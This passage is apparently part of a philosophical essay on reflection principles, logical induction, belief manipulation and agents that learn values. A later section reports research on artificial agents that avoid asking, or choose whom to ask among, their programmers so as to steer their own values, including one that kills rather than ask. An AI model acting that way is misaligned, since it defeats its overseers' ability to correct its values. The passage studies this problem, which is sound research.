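The traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only on proof would price a sentence's provability, not its truth. Under the criterion above, a trader might buy one share in each of two undecidable sentences, at $0.20 and $0.30, after a proof that at least one of them is true. The pair is worth at least $1 under every assignment of truth values consistent with that proof, so the trader counts as at least $0.50 richer, even though neither share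 will ever pay out.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of deduction. Their algorithm combines the traders into one and sets each day's prices so that the combined trader cannot profit. The inductor gives each possible value of a remote digit of pi a credence close to 0.1, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits better. It also learns patterns well before it can check them. For example, if a fast procedure generates theorems with enormously long proofs, the inductor learns to assign each theorem a credence near 1 long before its proof appears.

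A logical inductor's credences are coherent in the limit of infinite time, but they may not be on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that on day 17 it might give credence 0.12 to a conjunction and 0.01 to one of its two parts. A bookie could profit from that mismatch, but no trader can keep profiting from such mismatches forever at bounded risk.

### What a logical inductor expects of its later credences

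A logical inductor can have credences about its own credences, because its language can describe computer programs, including the one that produces those credences. Four theorems describe how it regards its later credences. Here $f(n)$ is a day later than $n$, such as $n+1$ or $2^n$, that the inductor can work out without too much computation. $\mathbb{E}_n(X)$ is its estimate on day $n$ of a quantity $X$ between 0 and 1. Quotation marks enclose a description of a quantity whose value the inductor may not know yet. The symbol $\approx_n$ means that the difference between the two sides tends to 0 as $n$ grows, and $\gtrsim_n$ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right tends to 0.

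The first theorem, Expected Future Expectations, covers any sequence of quantities $X_1, X_2, \dots$ whose descriptions a polynomial-time program can write out:

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X_n) \approx_n \mathbb{E}_n\bigl(\text{“}\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X_n)\text{”}\bigr)$$

A logical inductor's estimate today is close to its estimate of what it will estimate later. In outline, the reason is that a trader could otherwise profit from it, as a bookie could from the traveller who expected to drink. If the inductor kept pricing quantities below its forecasts of their later prices, a trader could buy them now, sell shares in the forecasts, and make a profit by settling both on the later day.

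No Expected Net Update is the special case for credences in sentences:

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \approx_n \mathbb{E}_n\bigl(\text{“}\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\text{”}\bigr)$$

This is the weaker consequence of Reflection, applied to an agent that learns by thinking. Let $\phi_n$ be the claim that a certain remote digit of pi is 7, where the digit is more remote for larger $n$. The reasoner comes to give each claim a credence of about 0.1, and the expected value it assigns to its later credence is also about 0.1, even if that later credence is sure to be 0 or 1. If it can tell what credences it will later have in a sequence of sentences, it learns to adopt them immediately.

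An average can come out right by accident, as it did for the potion that set the traveller's credence to 0.9 or 0.3 at random. The third theorem, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals, rules out such accidents. It multiplies both sides by a weight $w_{f(n)}$ between 0 and 1, which may depend on prices up to the later day as long as it varies continuously with them:

$$\mathbb{E}_n\bigl(\text{“}X_n \cdot w_{f(n)}\text{”}\bigr) \approx_n \mathbb{E}_n\bigl(\text{“}\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X_n) \cdot w_{f(n)}\text{”}\bigr)$$

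For the potion, let the weight be 1 if the later credence is 0.9 and 0 if it is 0.3. The left side is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the right side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A logical inductor cannot keep expecting its own thinking to affect its credences the way the potion does. The theorem also comes close to Reflection. If the weight is positive only when the later credence lies between 0.70 and 0.71, then the present credence, conditional on the later one being in that range, must in the long run lie in the same range.

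The last theorem, Self-Trust, concerns later credences above some level $p_n$:

$$\mathbb{E}_n\Bigl(\text{“}\mathbb{1}(\phi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\bigl(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p_n\bigr)\text{”}\Bigr) \gtrsim_n p_n\cdot \mathbb{E}_n\Bigl(\text{“}\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\bigl(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p_n\bigr)\text{”}\Bigr)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}(\phi_n)$ is 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. $\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta}(x>y)$ is a blurred test of whether $x$ is above $y$. It is 0 when $x$ is at most $y$, rises linearly to 1 at $x = y+\delta$, and stays at 1 for larger $x$. Roughly, then, if the reasoner supposes that its later credence in $\phi$ will be above $p$, its present credence in $\phi$ on that supposition is at least $p$. For example, suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its credence in some conjecture will be above 0.95 next year. Its present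 credence that both this will happen and the conjecture is true should be at least about 0.19, however unlikely the conjecture looks today.

To read these formulas as claims about conditional credence, we have to divide by the expected weight, which works only if that weight does not shrink towards 0. If the reasoner becomes ever more certain that its later credence will not exceed 0.95, both sides of the last formula tend to 0, and the theorem no longer constrains what the reasoner thinks conditional on that credence exceeding 0.95.

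A logical inductor bases its trust in its later credences on experience rather than proof, and that trust is high but short of certainty. An agent that tried to prove in advance that its later beliefs would be true would run into Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. The logical inductor avoids this obstacle, which also causes trouble for trust in successors. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the theorem makes even the standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves.

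### Sentences about the agent's own later credence

Blurred tests are necessary because some sentences are about the agent's own future credence in them. Let $\chi$ be true if and only if the agent's credence in $\chi$ tomorrow is below 0.5. A credence of 0.3 would then be too low, because it makes $\chi$ true, and a credence of 0.6 would be too high, because it makes $\chi$ false. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that your confidence in this same claim will be below 80 per cent at ten tomorrow morning. As ten o'clock approaches, becoming more confident in the claim gives you a reason to doubt it, and doubting it gives you a reason to become more confident again.

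*Logical Induction* considers sentences that are each true exactly when a logical inductor's credence in them is below a threshold $p$, and proves that the inductor's credences in a sequence of such sentences converge to $p$. With a threshold of 0.8, the credence ends up so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on. The credence looks 80 per cent likely to fall just below the threshold, which would make the sentence true, so 0.8 is also a reasonable credence to have.

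The exact form of reflection fails for these sentences. Suppose the agent knows that its credence in $\chi$ tomorrow will be either 0.4999 or 0.5001, with equal probability. If it will be 0.5001, $\chi$ is certainly false, so the agent's credence today in $\chi$, conditional on that value, should be 0, not 0.5001.

A version of Self-Trust with a sharp threshold at 0.5 would fail too. The later credence has a one-half chance of being above 0.5, so the agent's credence that it is above 0.5 and $\chi$ is true would have to be at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but it should be 0. If the sharp test is replaced with one that rises from 0 at 0.5 to 1 at 0.51, a later credence of 0.5001 gets a weight of only 0.01, and the requirement falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025. The remaining shortfall disappears as the later credence gets closer to 0.5, which is enough for the theorem.

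The traders need a similar restriction. If a trader could buy $\chi$ whenever its price was below 0.5 and sell it otherwise, it would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every trader's orders to vary continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

This failure of Reflection differs from those that drugs and forgetting cause, because the agent need not expect to reason badly. It also does not contradict Briggs's theorem, since no agent can meet the conditions of Qualified Reflection for $\chi$. If she were certain to conditionalize, whatever she learned would determine her later credence in $\chi$, and that credence would determine whether $\chi$ was true. She would then have to be certain of $\chi$ when it was false, or certain that $\chi$ was false when it was true.

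Other researchers avoid the same paradox by using randomness. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a machine is to output 1, even when the machine can consult the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a machine that queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is more than one half, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle can be consistent only by answering at random. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) defines the oracle so that it must answer correctly when the probability is above or below the threshold in the question, but may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. In both approaches, the agent has to give up exact knowledge of its own opinion at the one point where that knowledge would be self-defeating.

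### One question on one day

The self-trust theorems do not cover the traveller's question, which is about one digit tomorrow. For any margin of error, the two sides of the formula stay within that margin after some day, but the theorems set no limit on how late that day is. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the guarantees hold either asymptotically, "with poor convergence bounds", or in the limit, and they call their account theoretically interesting but impractical.

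"Logical Induction" also proves that if we change a logical inductor's credences on any finite number of days, however badly, the result is still a logical inductor. For example, it could give every sentence a credence of 0 on day 23. This is roughly because a trader can win only a bounded amount in a finite number of days, and exploitation requires unbounded profit. So an agent could expect on each of its first million days to be more confident the next day, and still satisfy the logical induction criterion. No finite record of an agent's credences can show whether it satisfies the criterion.

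The theorems also concern sequences of sentences, and using a sequence that repeats the traveller's question every day does not help much. The reasoner's credence in that sentence will eventually match its forecast, but perhaps only after it has calculated the digit, when both are 0 or 1 and it has no further change in credence to foresee.

Even a reasoner with the right credences may have a bad record for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. In each cluster, the sentences are all true or all false, depending on whether one very remote digit of pi is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a credence of 0.5. But after a cluster of a billion true sentences, at least nine tenths of the sentences so far will have been true. Van Fraassen judged his weather forecaster partly by the record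 that the forecaster's procedures were bound to produce, but here a record that looks just as bad is no sign of a fault in the reasoner.

The results establish that an agent can foresee that thinking will change its mind and still, in the long run, not systematically disagree with the opinions it will reach. So the foreseen change is not in itself an inconsistency. Conditionalization is a rule for what to believe after learning new evidence, and the results don't provide a corresponding rule for each step of thought. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that the way their algorithm updates is not very transparent, and leave open whether a more principled account of the individual steps is possible. They also consider it unclear how far logical induction can explain cases like Einstein's, in which old evidence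 supports a theory someone has only just thought of.

Later work has not closed this gap. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) deals with choices rather than credences, but one of its central kinds of guarantee is again about long-run averages. One theorem shows that if an agent can always choose a reward that looks to it like a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, it earns at least 1/2 per round on average, in the limit. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty, not the settled one.

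### Looking for a rule that applies at once

A rule for single questions would have to hold exactly at every step. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) look for such a rule in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They consider a hypothetical algorithm $\mathbb{G}$ that estimates a mathematical quantity $Y$ given a set of arguments $\Pi$, which need not be proofs.

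In their main example, $Y$ is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120. With nothing to go on, each digit is worth 4.5 on average, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs the estimate is 78, which is exact. The estimator should not be able to foresee this fall of 12 at the start. Christiano and colleagues call the requirement iterated estimation. If $\Pi'$ is a part of $\Pi$, then

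$$\mathbb{G}\bigl(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\bigr) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi')$$

After the first proof, for instance, the algorithm should estimate that its estimate after the second will be 90.5. A companion requirement, error orthogonality, is that none of the algorithm's existing estimates should help it predict its error. This requirement plays much the same role as the weights in the third self-trust theorem. Both requirements apply to a single question and do not depend on a limit.

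An estimator might meet the first requirement with a trick, by recognizing any question about its own later estimate and repeating its present one. A traveller who did this would answer "0.1" when asked what she expected to think about the digit tomorrow, without having considered how she was going to reason. Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how an estimator works in general. They leave open whether adding other requirements, such as respect for proofs, would rule out the trick.

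They also try a version that doesn't involve the estimator's estimates about itself. It requires the errors to average out to zero over a range of similar problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. In one of their two test problems, they prove that even a linear estimator that meets this standard is #P-hard to compute, which makes it impractical. In the other, they can compute an accurate estimator for the permanent of a matrix (a number defined like the determinant, but without the minus signs). But it sometimes gives negative answers for matrices whose entries are all positive, even though their permanents must be positive. They conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed.

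An outside observer can still test the averages, as *Martingale Score* (2025) does for language models that reason their way to an answer. It measures how well a model's credence before reasoning predicts the change that follows. Under the rule that present credence equals expected later credence, it should not predict the change at all. If high credences tend to go higher and low ones lower, the model is entrenching what it already believed. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this test works on a finite sample, but it detects a predictable change only if the change varies with the starting credence. A model whose credence rose by 0.05 every time it thought would pass, even though anyone could predict the rise and the model could have made it without thinking.

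### What the trust covers

In the self-trust theorems, $\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}$ stands for the output of a particular program on a particular day. If the program runs undisturbed, the agent will believe that output. If something damages its memory, the agent's belief can differ from the output, and the theorems apply only to the output. The traveller who will drink tonight can trust the answer she would reach by thinking clearly until tomorrow and still distrust the answer she will actually give. To decide how far to rely on her actual later belief, she needs an estimate of the damage, such as the one Briggs's discount provides.

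Someone might also steer a logical inductor's credences without damaging its memory, by choosing which proofs it sees first, even if every proof is sound. There is no limit on how long the credences may take to settle, so this influence might last a long time.

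## Belief changes brought about by another party

Choosing the order of proofs is only one way to steer what somebody believes. Suppose a man from the toll company wants the traveller to believe that the bridge is sound. He could give her evidence, for instance by taking her underneath to see the ironwork. He could choose which evidence reaches her, passing on favourable reports and withholding unfavourable ones. Or he could alter her credence directly, with a drug or a machine, without giving her any evidence.

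She may resent all three, but her resentment doesn't reliably indicate which of the resulting beliefs she should discount. A teacher also changes beliefs from outside, often with a particular conclusion in mind, and a pupil who reaches that conclusion through sound proofs has learned something. Wishful thinking can distort beliefs without anyone else's involvement. If the traveller owns a house across the river and tends to believe whatever suits her, she may talk herself into a credence of 0.95 by tomorrow, and it will be no more reliable than the same credence after a night of drinking.

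### The brainwashing machine

*Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You* argues that someone who already knows what her later self will conclude should adopt the conclusion now and skip the studying. A commenter replied with the example of someone about to be forced into a brainwashing machine that she knows will make her believe the moon is made of green cheese. The advice implies that she should believe this before she enters the machine.

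The essay compares a good reasoner to a deep stock market, where traders who foresee a higher price tomorrow buy today, which raises the price immediately. This comparison makes the advice look safer than it is. A trader who knew that everyone would be brainwashed tonight into overvaluing a company should buy its shares because she could sell them tomorrow at the higher price, but a believer isn't paid for agreeing with her later self.

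The machine resembles Christensen's drug LSQ, but discussion of it produced two competing explanations of why the advice doesn't apply. The first relies on the essay's proviso that the later credences must be "arrived at using your own reasoning process". A machine that convinces you by showing you evidence meets this condition, but one that replaces your brain with a believer's brain does not. The second explanation is that anyone who regards the machine as a brainwashing machine, rather than a store of knowledge about the moon, thinks it breaks the correspondence between beliefs and facts. On this view, the agent should ask whether, judging by her current beliefs, her later belief will depend on the truth.

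Both explanations give the right result in the green cheese case, so we need cases where their results differ. One commenter describes a loop in which you predict that you will raise your credence in some claim to 93 per cent, follow the advice by raising it now, and so make the prediction come true. You carry out every step yourself, without interference, but the same steps would have taken you to 93 per cent on any claim. A defender of the own-reasoning view can reply that this isn't really reasoning. That seems right, but it requires a standard for what counts as reasoning, and the obvious standard is that reasoning tends to lead to the truth.

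Now take a machine that does track the truth but bypasses the traveller's reasoning. It examines the bridge, reaches the correct verdict 95 per cent of the time whether the bridge is sound or not, and sets her credence without showing her anything. If the verdict is "sound", it gives her the credence she would have reached by conditionalizing on that verdict:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.57}{0.59} \approx 0.966$$

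If the verdict is "unsound", the machine sets her credence to 0.03/0.41, or about 0.073. She will cross only in the first case, which by her present credences is worth 0.57 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 5.3. If she trusts the machine this far, she should prefer it to the inspector, whose report was worth only 3.8 to her. Her present credence, conditional on the machine later setting her credence to 0.966, should then also be 0.966.

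The second view therefore handles these cases better, although the first is right about something that happens afterwards. Someone who has reasoned her way to a belief can recheck the steps and find a mistake, but the traveller who leaves the machine has no steps to recheck. She would feel just as sure if it had set every customer's confidence to 0.966, so her trust has to rest entirely on what she knew before she went in. Van Fraassen could add that she cannot avow the new belief as an opinion she has managed herself. But she can lack this standing as the belief's author and still be right to rely on it when she decides whether to cross.

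### What it is worth to prevent tampering

Suppose no inspection is due, and tonight the man from the toll company will set her credence to 0.95 regardless of the bridge's condition. She will then cross. By her present credence, crossing is worth −2 and staying is worth 0, so binding herself to stay, perhaps by leaving her boots with a friend, is worth up to 2 to her. This works only if the friend refuses to return the boots, because after the tampering she will value crossing at 8.5 and will offer nearly that much to get them back.

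She would pay nothing to stop him from setting her credence to 0.65, because crossing only becomes worthwhile at 2/3, so she would stay either way. Setting it to 0.10 would be a much larger distortion, but it would not harm her either, as long as no other choice depends on that credence.

The agent has more to lose if the inspector reports before the tampering. Without the tampering, she would cross only after a pass, which is worth 3.8, but now she will cross whatever the result, which is worth −2. Leaving her boots with a friend who never returns them would bring her back to 0. If the friend returns them only after a pass, she gets the full 3.8, which is 5.8 more than she would get with no restraint. The best protection against a distorted belief may therefore be a restraint that still depends on the evidence.

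### Evidence that somebody has selected

A persuader can change someone's beliefs by selecting evidence, without saying anything false. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. This is true, but he does not say everything he knows. The example raises the question of how far he can change the beliefs of a buyer who understands what he is doing.

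In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow considers people who choose which evidence they see. Derek Parfit had suggested that someone who wanted to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow thinks this wouldn't work. If she is confident that the believers' books contain impressive arguments, she must already be confident that such arguments exist, and her present opinion should take them into account. Reading the books will strengthen her belief only if the arguments are better than she expected, and should weaken it if they are worse. He compares her to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. The case may sound damning, but the juror knew the prosecution would leave out whatever favoured the defendant, so she should keep an open mind until she has heard the defence.

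Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if, on average by the inquirer's own probabilities, the claim will have more support at the end than at the start. He argues that nobody can knowingly bias her own inquiry in this way. He sets aside tricks that exploit a failure to weigh evidence properly, such as printing one side's case in Comic Sans to make it less convincing. His conclusion depends on the principle that a person's evidence always settles what her evidence is, which many philosophers reject.

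The same reasoning applies when another party selects the evidence, if the agent knows how he selects it. Her expected later credence still equals her present one, but he may control what she does. Suppose the toll company designs the inspection, tells the traveller the design, and arranges for it to pass every sound bridge and three quarters of the unsound ones. A pass then has probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 and raises her credence that the bridge is sound to 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, where she is just willing to cross. A fail lowers it to 0. Her expected later credence is still 0.6, but the company now has a 90 per cent chance of getting her across without deceiving her, whereas she would have stayed at home without an inspection. By her own credences the inspection is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 0, so she expects to be no worse off, but she gets none of the benefit that an honest inspection would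 have given her.

### The bribed inspector

The company might instead bribe the original inspector. Let $b$ be the probability that it does, whatever the condition of the bridge, and suppose that a bribed inspector always reports a pass. His report may then be false, but it is still true that he reported a pass, and this is what the traveller learns. Her probability that the bridge is sound and he reports a pass is 0.54 + 0.06$b$, because the bribe turns sound bridges that would have failed into passes. For an unsound bridge, it is 0.08 + 0.32$b$. The plan to cross on a reported pass is worth

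$$10(0.54 + 0.06b) - 20(0.08 + 0.32b) = 3.8 - 5.8b$$

If the traveller forgets about the bribe before the report arrives, a reported pass takes her credence to 0.871, as it would if the inspector were certain to be honest. Salow allows forgetting as an exception to his argument. For example, someone could ask a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, and then forget that she had asked.

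| Chance of a bribe | Credence after a reported pass, if she remembers | Same, if she forgets | Value of crossing on a reported pass | Cost of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.871 | 0.871 | 3.80 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.760 | 0.871 | 2.06 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.636 | 0.871 | −0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.871 | −2.00 | 2.00 |

At $b$ = 0.3, the forgetful traveller is too confident, but this does no harm, because she should cross on a reported pass anyway: even a credence of 0.760 is above 2/3. Forgetting changes her act for the worse only when $b$ is above 3.8/5.8, or about 0.655. Above that value, a traveller who remembered the bribe would stay at home, so the forgetful traveller would benefit from carrying a note about the inspector. At $b$ = 1, the report carries no information, and forgetting leaves her 2 worse off, the same loss as when the man from the company set her credence to 0.95.

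A foreseen distortion is therefore worth preventing only where it would change what the agent does. The bribe still harms her at $b$ = 0.3. An honest inspector would be worth 1.74 more to her, because his warnings would sometimes stop her from crossing when the bribed one lets her go, and remembering the bribe does not give her those warnings.

The lesson also assumes that she faces a single choice and values true beliefs only for helping her make it. If crossing an unsound bridge were worth −40, she would need a credence of 0.8 to cross, which lies between 0.760 and 0.871. At $b$ = 0.3, forgetting would then lead her to cross, which would be worth 5.58 − 7.04 = −1.46. An agent that will use the same belief in many decisions, some of which it can't foresee, has good reason to write the note even if it would make the first decision correctly without the note.

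The source of her figure for $b$ also matters. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* describes two camps of sources, each with an unknown and varying reliability. Anyone persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. To judge the reports, a reader needs a view of which sources are reliable, but that view depends partly on which reports the reader has already accepted. Salow's argument still applies to someone with a definite prior over all the combinations of facts and sources. But few people have such a prior, and two people with slightly different starting points could read the same news and reach very different conclusions.

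### Steering an agent with true proofs

An agent under logical uncertainty is more vulnerable to a persuader, who can shift its beliefs a long way using only sound proofs, as Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018). A simple version of the argument, which he credits mainly to Garrabrant, concerns an agent that conditionalizes on each theorem it sees. The agent's credences are computable, obey Boolean logic and are never 0 for a theorem.

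For any claim $x$ that the agent is unsure of, there is some provable sentence $t$ to which it gives a credence of at most 1/2 on the supposition that $x$ is true. If there weren't, we could separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones by checking which have a credence above 1/2 given $x$, and no algorithm can separate them. The persuader finds such a $t$ and proves to the agent that if $x$ is true, so is $t$. This is easy because $t$ is a theorem and so follows from anything. The agent must now discard every possibility in which $x$ is true and $t$ is false. These make up at least half of its credence in $x$, and it discards no possibilities in which $x$ is false. The odds on $x$ therefore fall by at least half.

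If the agent's probability for $x$ starts at 1/2 and the odds exactly halve each time, the probability falls to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9, and is below 0.001 after ten such proofs. The persuader can push it up again by proving that various refutable sentences imply $x$. If nobody ever proves or refutes $x$ itself, he can keep doing this forever. Demski's real example of the downward push is that mathematicians may lose some confidence in the axiom of choice when they learn that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them as two balls of the original size.

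The trick works because the persuader tells the agent less than he knows. Suppose the agent's credence in $x$ is 1/2, and it thinks $t$ has an even chance of being true whether or not $x$ is true. A proof of $t$ would leave its credence in $x$ at 1/2, while a proof of the weaker statement "if $x$, then $t$" would lower it to 1/3. This suggests the remedy that worked for the traveller, which is to allow for how the persuader selects his proofs.

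In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski sketches a proof that agents of a closely related kind cannot resist a persuader just by predicting it. The persuader can go through all the theorems of arithmetic in a predictable order, proving each time that $x$ implies the next one. This drives the agent's credence in an undecidable $x$ towards 0, even if the agent has far more computing power than the persuader. To resist, the agent would have to give the whole infinite series of implications a positive probability conditional on $x$. But $x$ and the implications together yield every theorem of arithmetic, so this would mean giving a positive probability to a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which no computable prior of this kind can do.

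Demski's persuader stands for a bad order of proofs inside the agent's own theorem-prover, which worries him more than hostile persuaders do. An agent that works alone and proves only truths could mislead itself in the same way, so this problem, like wishful thinking, doesn't require another party.

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that limits how far another party can move an agent's beliefs. The agent treats mathematics as if nature were announcing true sentences one at a time. It assumes that nature draws each sentence at random from a fixed distribution $\mu$, which gives every sentence positive probability, and discards any that contradicts the earlier ones by Boolean logic. The agent's credence in a sentence is the probability that it will turn up somewhere in the series. When the agent sees a proof, it conditionalizes on the theorem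 having been announced next, not merely on its being true.

While $S$ is undecided, it could always be the next sentence, and so could its negation. The credence in $S$ therefore obeys

$$\mu(S) \;\le\; P(S) \;\le\; 1-\mu(\neg S)$$

however cunningly somebody chooses the proofs. The credences also converge, even for sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. The limit depends only on which sentences eventually appear, and their order makes no difference.

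The bounds are weak for most sentences. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's introduction to the result for a wider audience, points out that the probabilities in $\mu$ must add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have more than any given amount. At most a hundred can have 0.01 or more. If $S$ and its negation each have one in a million, the bounds allow the credence in $S$ to go almost anywhere between 0 and 1 before it settles. Eisenstat's agent also never notices that somebody is choosing the proofs. It keeps expecting the next sentence to be a random draw from $\mu$, even after a long run of theorems that all count as evidence against $S$. This fixed assumption happens to keep its credences within the bounds, whereas the traveller protected herself by understanding the inspector's motives.

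Demski wanted the agent to conditionalize on proofs despite the risk, because he thought an agent that handled proofs in some other way would, on reflection, want to rewrite itself. If only conditionalizing agents could approve of themselves, and all of them were easy to steer, then every reflectively consistent agent would be easy to steer. Eisenstat's agent conditionalizes but is not easy to steer, so this problem is less general than it first appeared. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski also withdraws some of his support for the original argument and calls the logical constraints he had placed on the agent highly questionable as a model of bounded rationality.

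### Changes of value

In the cases so far, the agent could ask whether its later belief would depend on the facts. That question does not usually apply to a change in what the agent wants. Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him want to kill people because he judges the results by his current values, and the pill need not make him better informed about anything.

He would also refuse a pill that made him believe that killing harms nobody, since it would lead to the same deaths. But after taking this pill, he might see a victim and begin to doubt his new belief, whereas nothing he saw would count against the desire that the first pill gave him. According to Arbital, we can similarly expect an artificial agent that improves itself to correct a misunderstanding of general relativity as it gets better at understanding the world, but not to correct a desire for paperclips.

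The traveller's case shows how slowly a belief can be corrected. If the man from the toll company sets her credence that the bridge is sound to 0.95 and the bridge then fails an inspection, her credence falls only to 0.095/0.135, or about 0.704, and she still crosses. A second, independent fail would lower it to about 0.229, and she would not cross. She can recover in this way only if he changed her credence once and left her way of responding to evidence alone. If he has also taught her to regard a fail as a good sign, further fails will make her more confident that the bridge is sound. And if he has made her enjoy danger so much that crossing an unsound bridge is worth +5 to her, she will cross whatever the inspector reports, even if her beliefs are accurate.

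### Agents that learn their values from others

A change in an agent's values can count as learning if the agent regards its present values as provisional and treats what people tell it as evidence about the right ones. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows that such an agent may have a motive to influence what people tell it.

His example, taken from an Eddie Izzard sketch, is an agent that is split 50–50 on whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. It knows they would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it remains undecided and gives each death a weight of one half, so three deaths score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore decides not to ask, and kills three people. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking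 would score 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to ask, even though it already knows the answer.

The agent foresees the answer without letting the answer affect its present values. Armstrong traces the fault to a failure of something like Reflection, and proposes a matching requirement, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. Let $C(u)$ be the claim that $u$ is the correct utility function, meaning the correct way of scoring outcomes. Then for every action $a$ open to the agent,

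$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(C(u)\mid a)\bigr] = P(C(u))$$

The left side is the credence in $C(u)$ that the agent expects to have if it does $a$. An agent that satisfied this condition would already be sure that cake was right, and would gain nothing by keeping quiet.

As with the potion that set the traveller's credence at random, the expected credence can be right even when the individual credences are wrong. Suppose the agent will soon learn which of the two things it can make three of and which only one. It plans to make three of the easy one, for an expected score of 1.5. A reliable source then offers to tell it that the hard one is the right option. If the agent listens, it will make one of the hard option and score 1. It would therefore prefer not to listen, although its expected credence in "cake" is 0.5 either way. Armstrong strengthens the requirement so that it holds conditional on every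 fact, but admits that this may be too strong to be useful.

He also describes an agent that avoids the problem by being indifferent to changes in its values. Whenever its values change, a correction to its score cancels whatever it would have gained or lost, so it has no motive to hasten or prevent the change. However, the agent does not care about its future values until it has them. If it will start to value cakes tomorrow, it would still throw out all the flour today for a slight gain in what it values now.

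*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) extends this work with the example of a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. The child scores 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its values by choosing whom to ask. It will ask its mother even if doing so lowers the score for either career by 1, because 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

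The child's learning process becomes unriggable if the choice of parent makes no difference to the average, for example if each parent is independently as likely to give one answer as the other. But an agent may still be able to manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The reward for white winning and the reward for black winning each keep a probability of one half, so the average is unchanged, but the agent can now earn its reward by losing, which is much easier. To exclude this, Armstrong and colleagues define a stricter property. They call a process uninfluenceable if the right values depend only on the environment, so that the agent can discover them but cannot affect them. The child's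 process is uninfluenceable if its parents are certain to agree, because asking either of them then reveals the same fact. Armstrong and colleagues remark that learning values in this way is similar to Bayesian updating.

In one experiment, simple learning agents moved around a small grid. Money lay one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father stood one square west and the mother two squares east. An agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" if asked learned never to ask them and to go straight for the money. This scored 4.9 by the agent's own undecided values and −0.1 by the values its parents would have given it.

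One remedy is to tie the agent's values to something it cannot affect, such as what somebody would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent could still forge a note, but it would not learn from the forgery what that person would have written. This method requires the teachers to settle a great deal beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, meaning that the agent can steer what it learns. Teachers who keep the power to correct the agent's values therefore also give it a reason to influence them.

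## When a better-informed later self would break the earlier plan

An agent can foresee conflict with its later self even when nobody interferes with its beliefs or values. The later self may learn something true, respond to it correctly, and therefore abandon the plan that the earlier self judged best.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the standard case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). The smaller sums used here come from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Someone who can predict the traveller perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks her for $10. On tails, he gives her $100 if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. She knows the arrangement and has good reason to trust him.

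| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −10 | +100 | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

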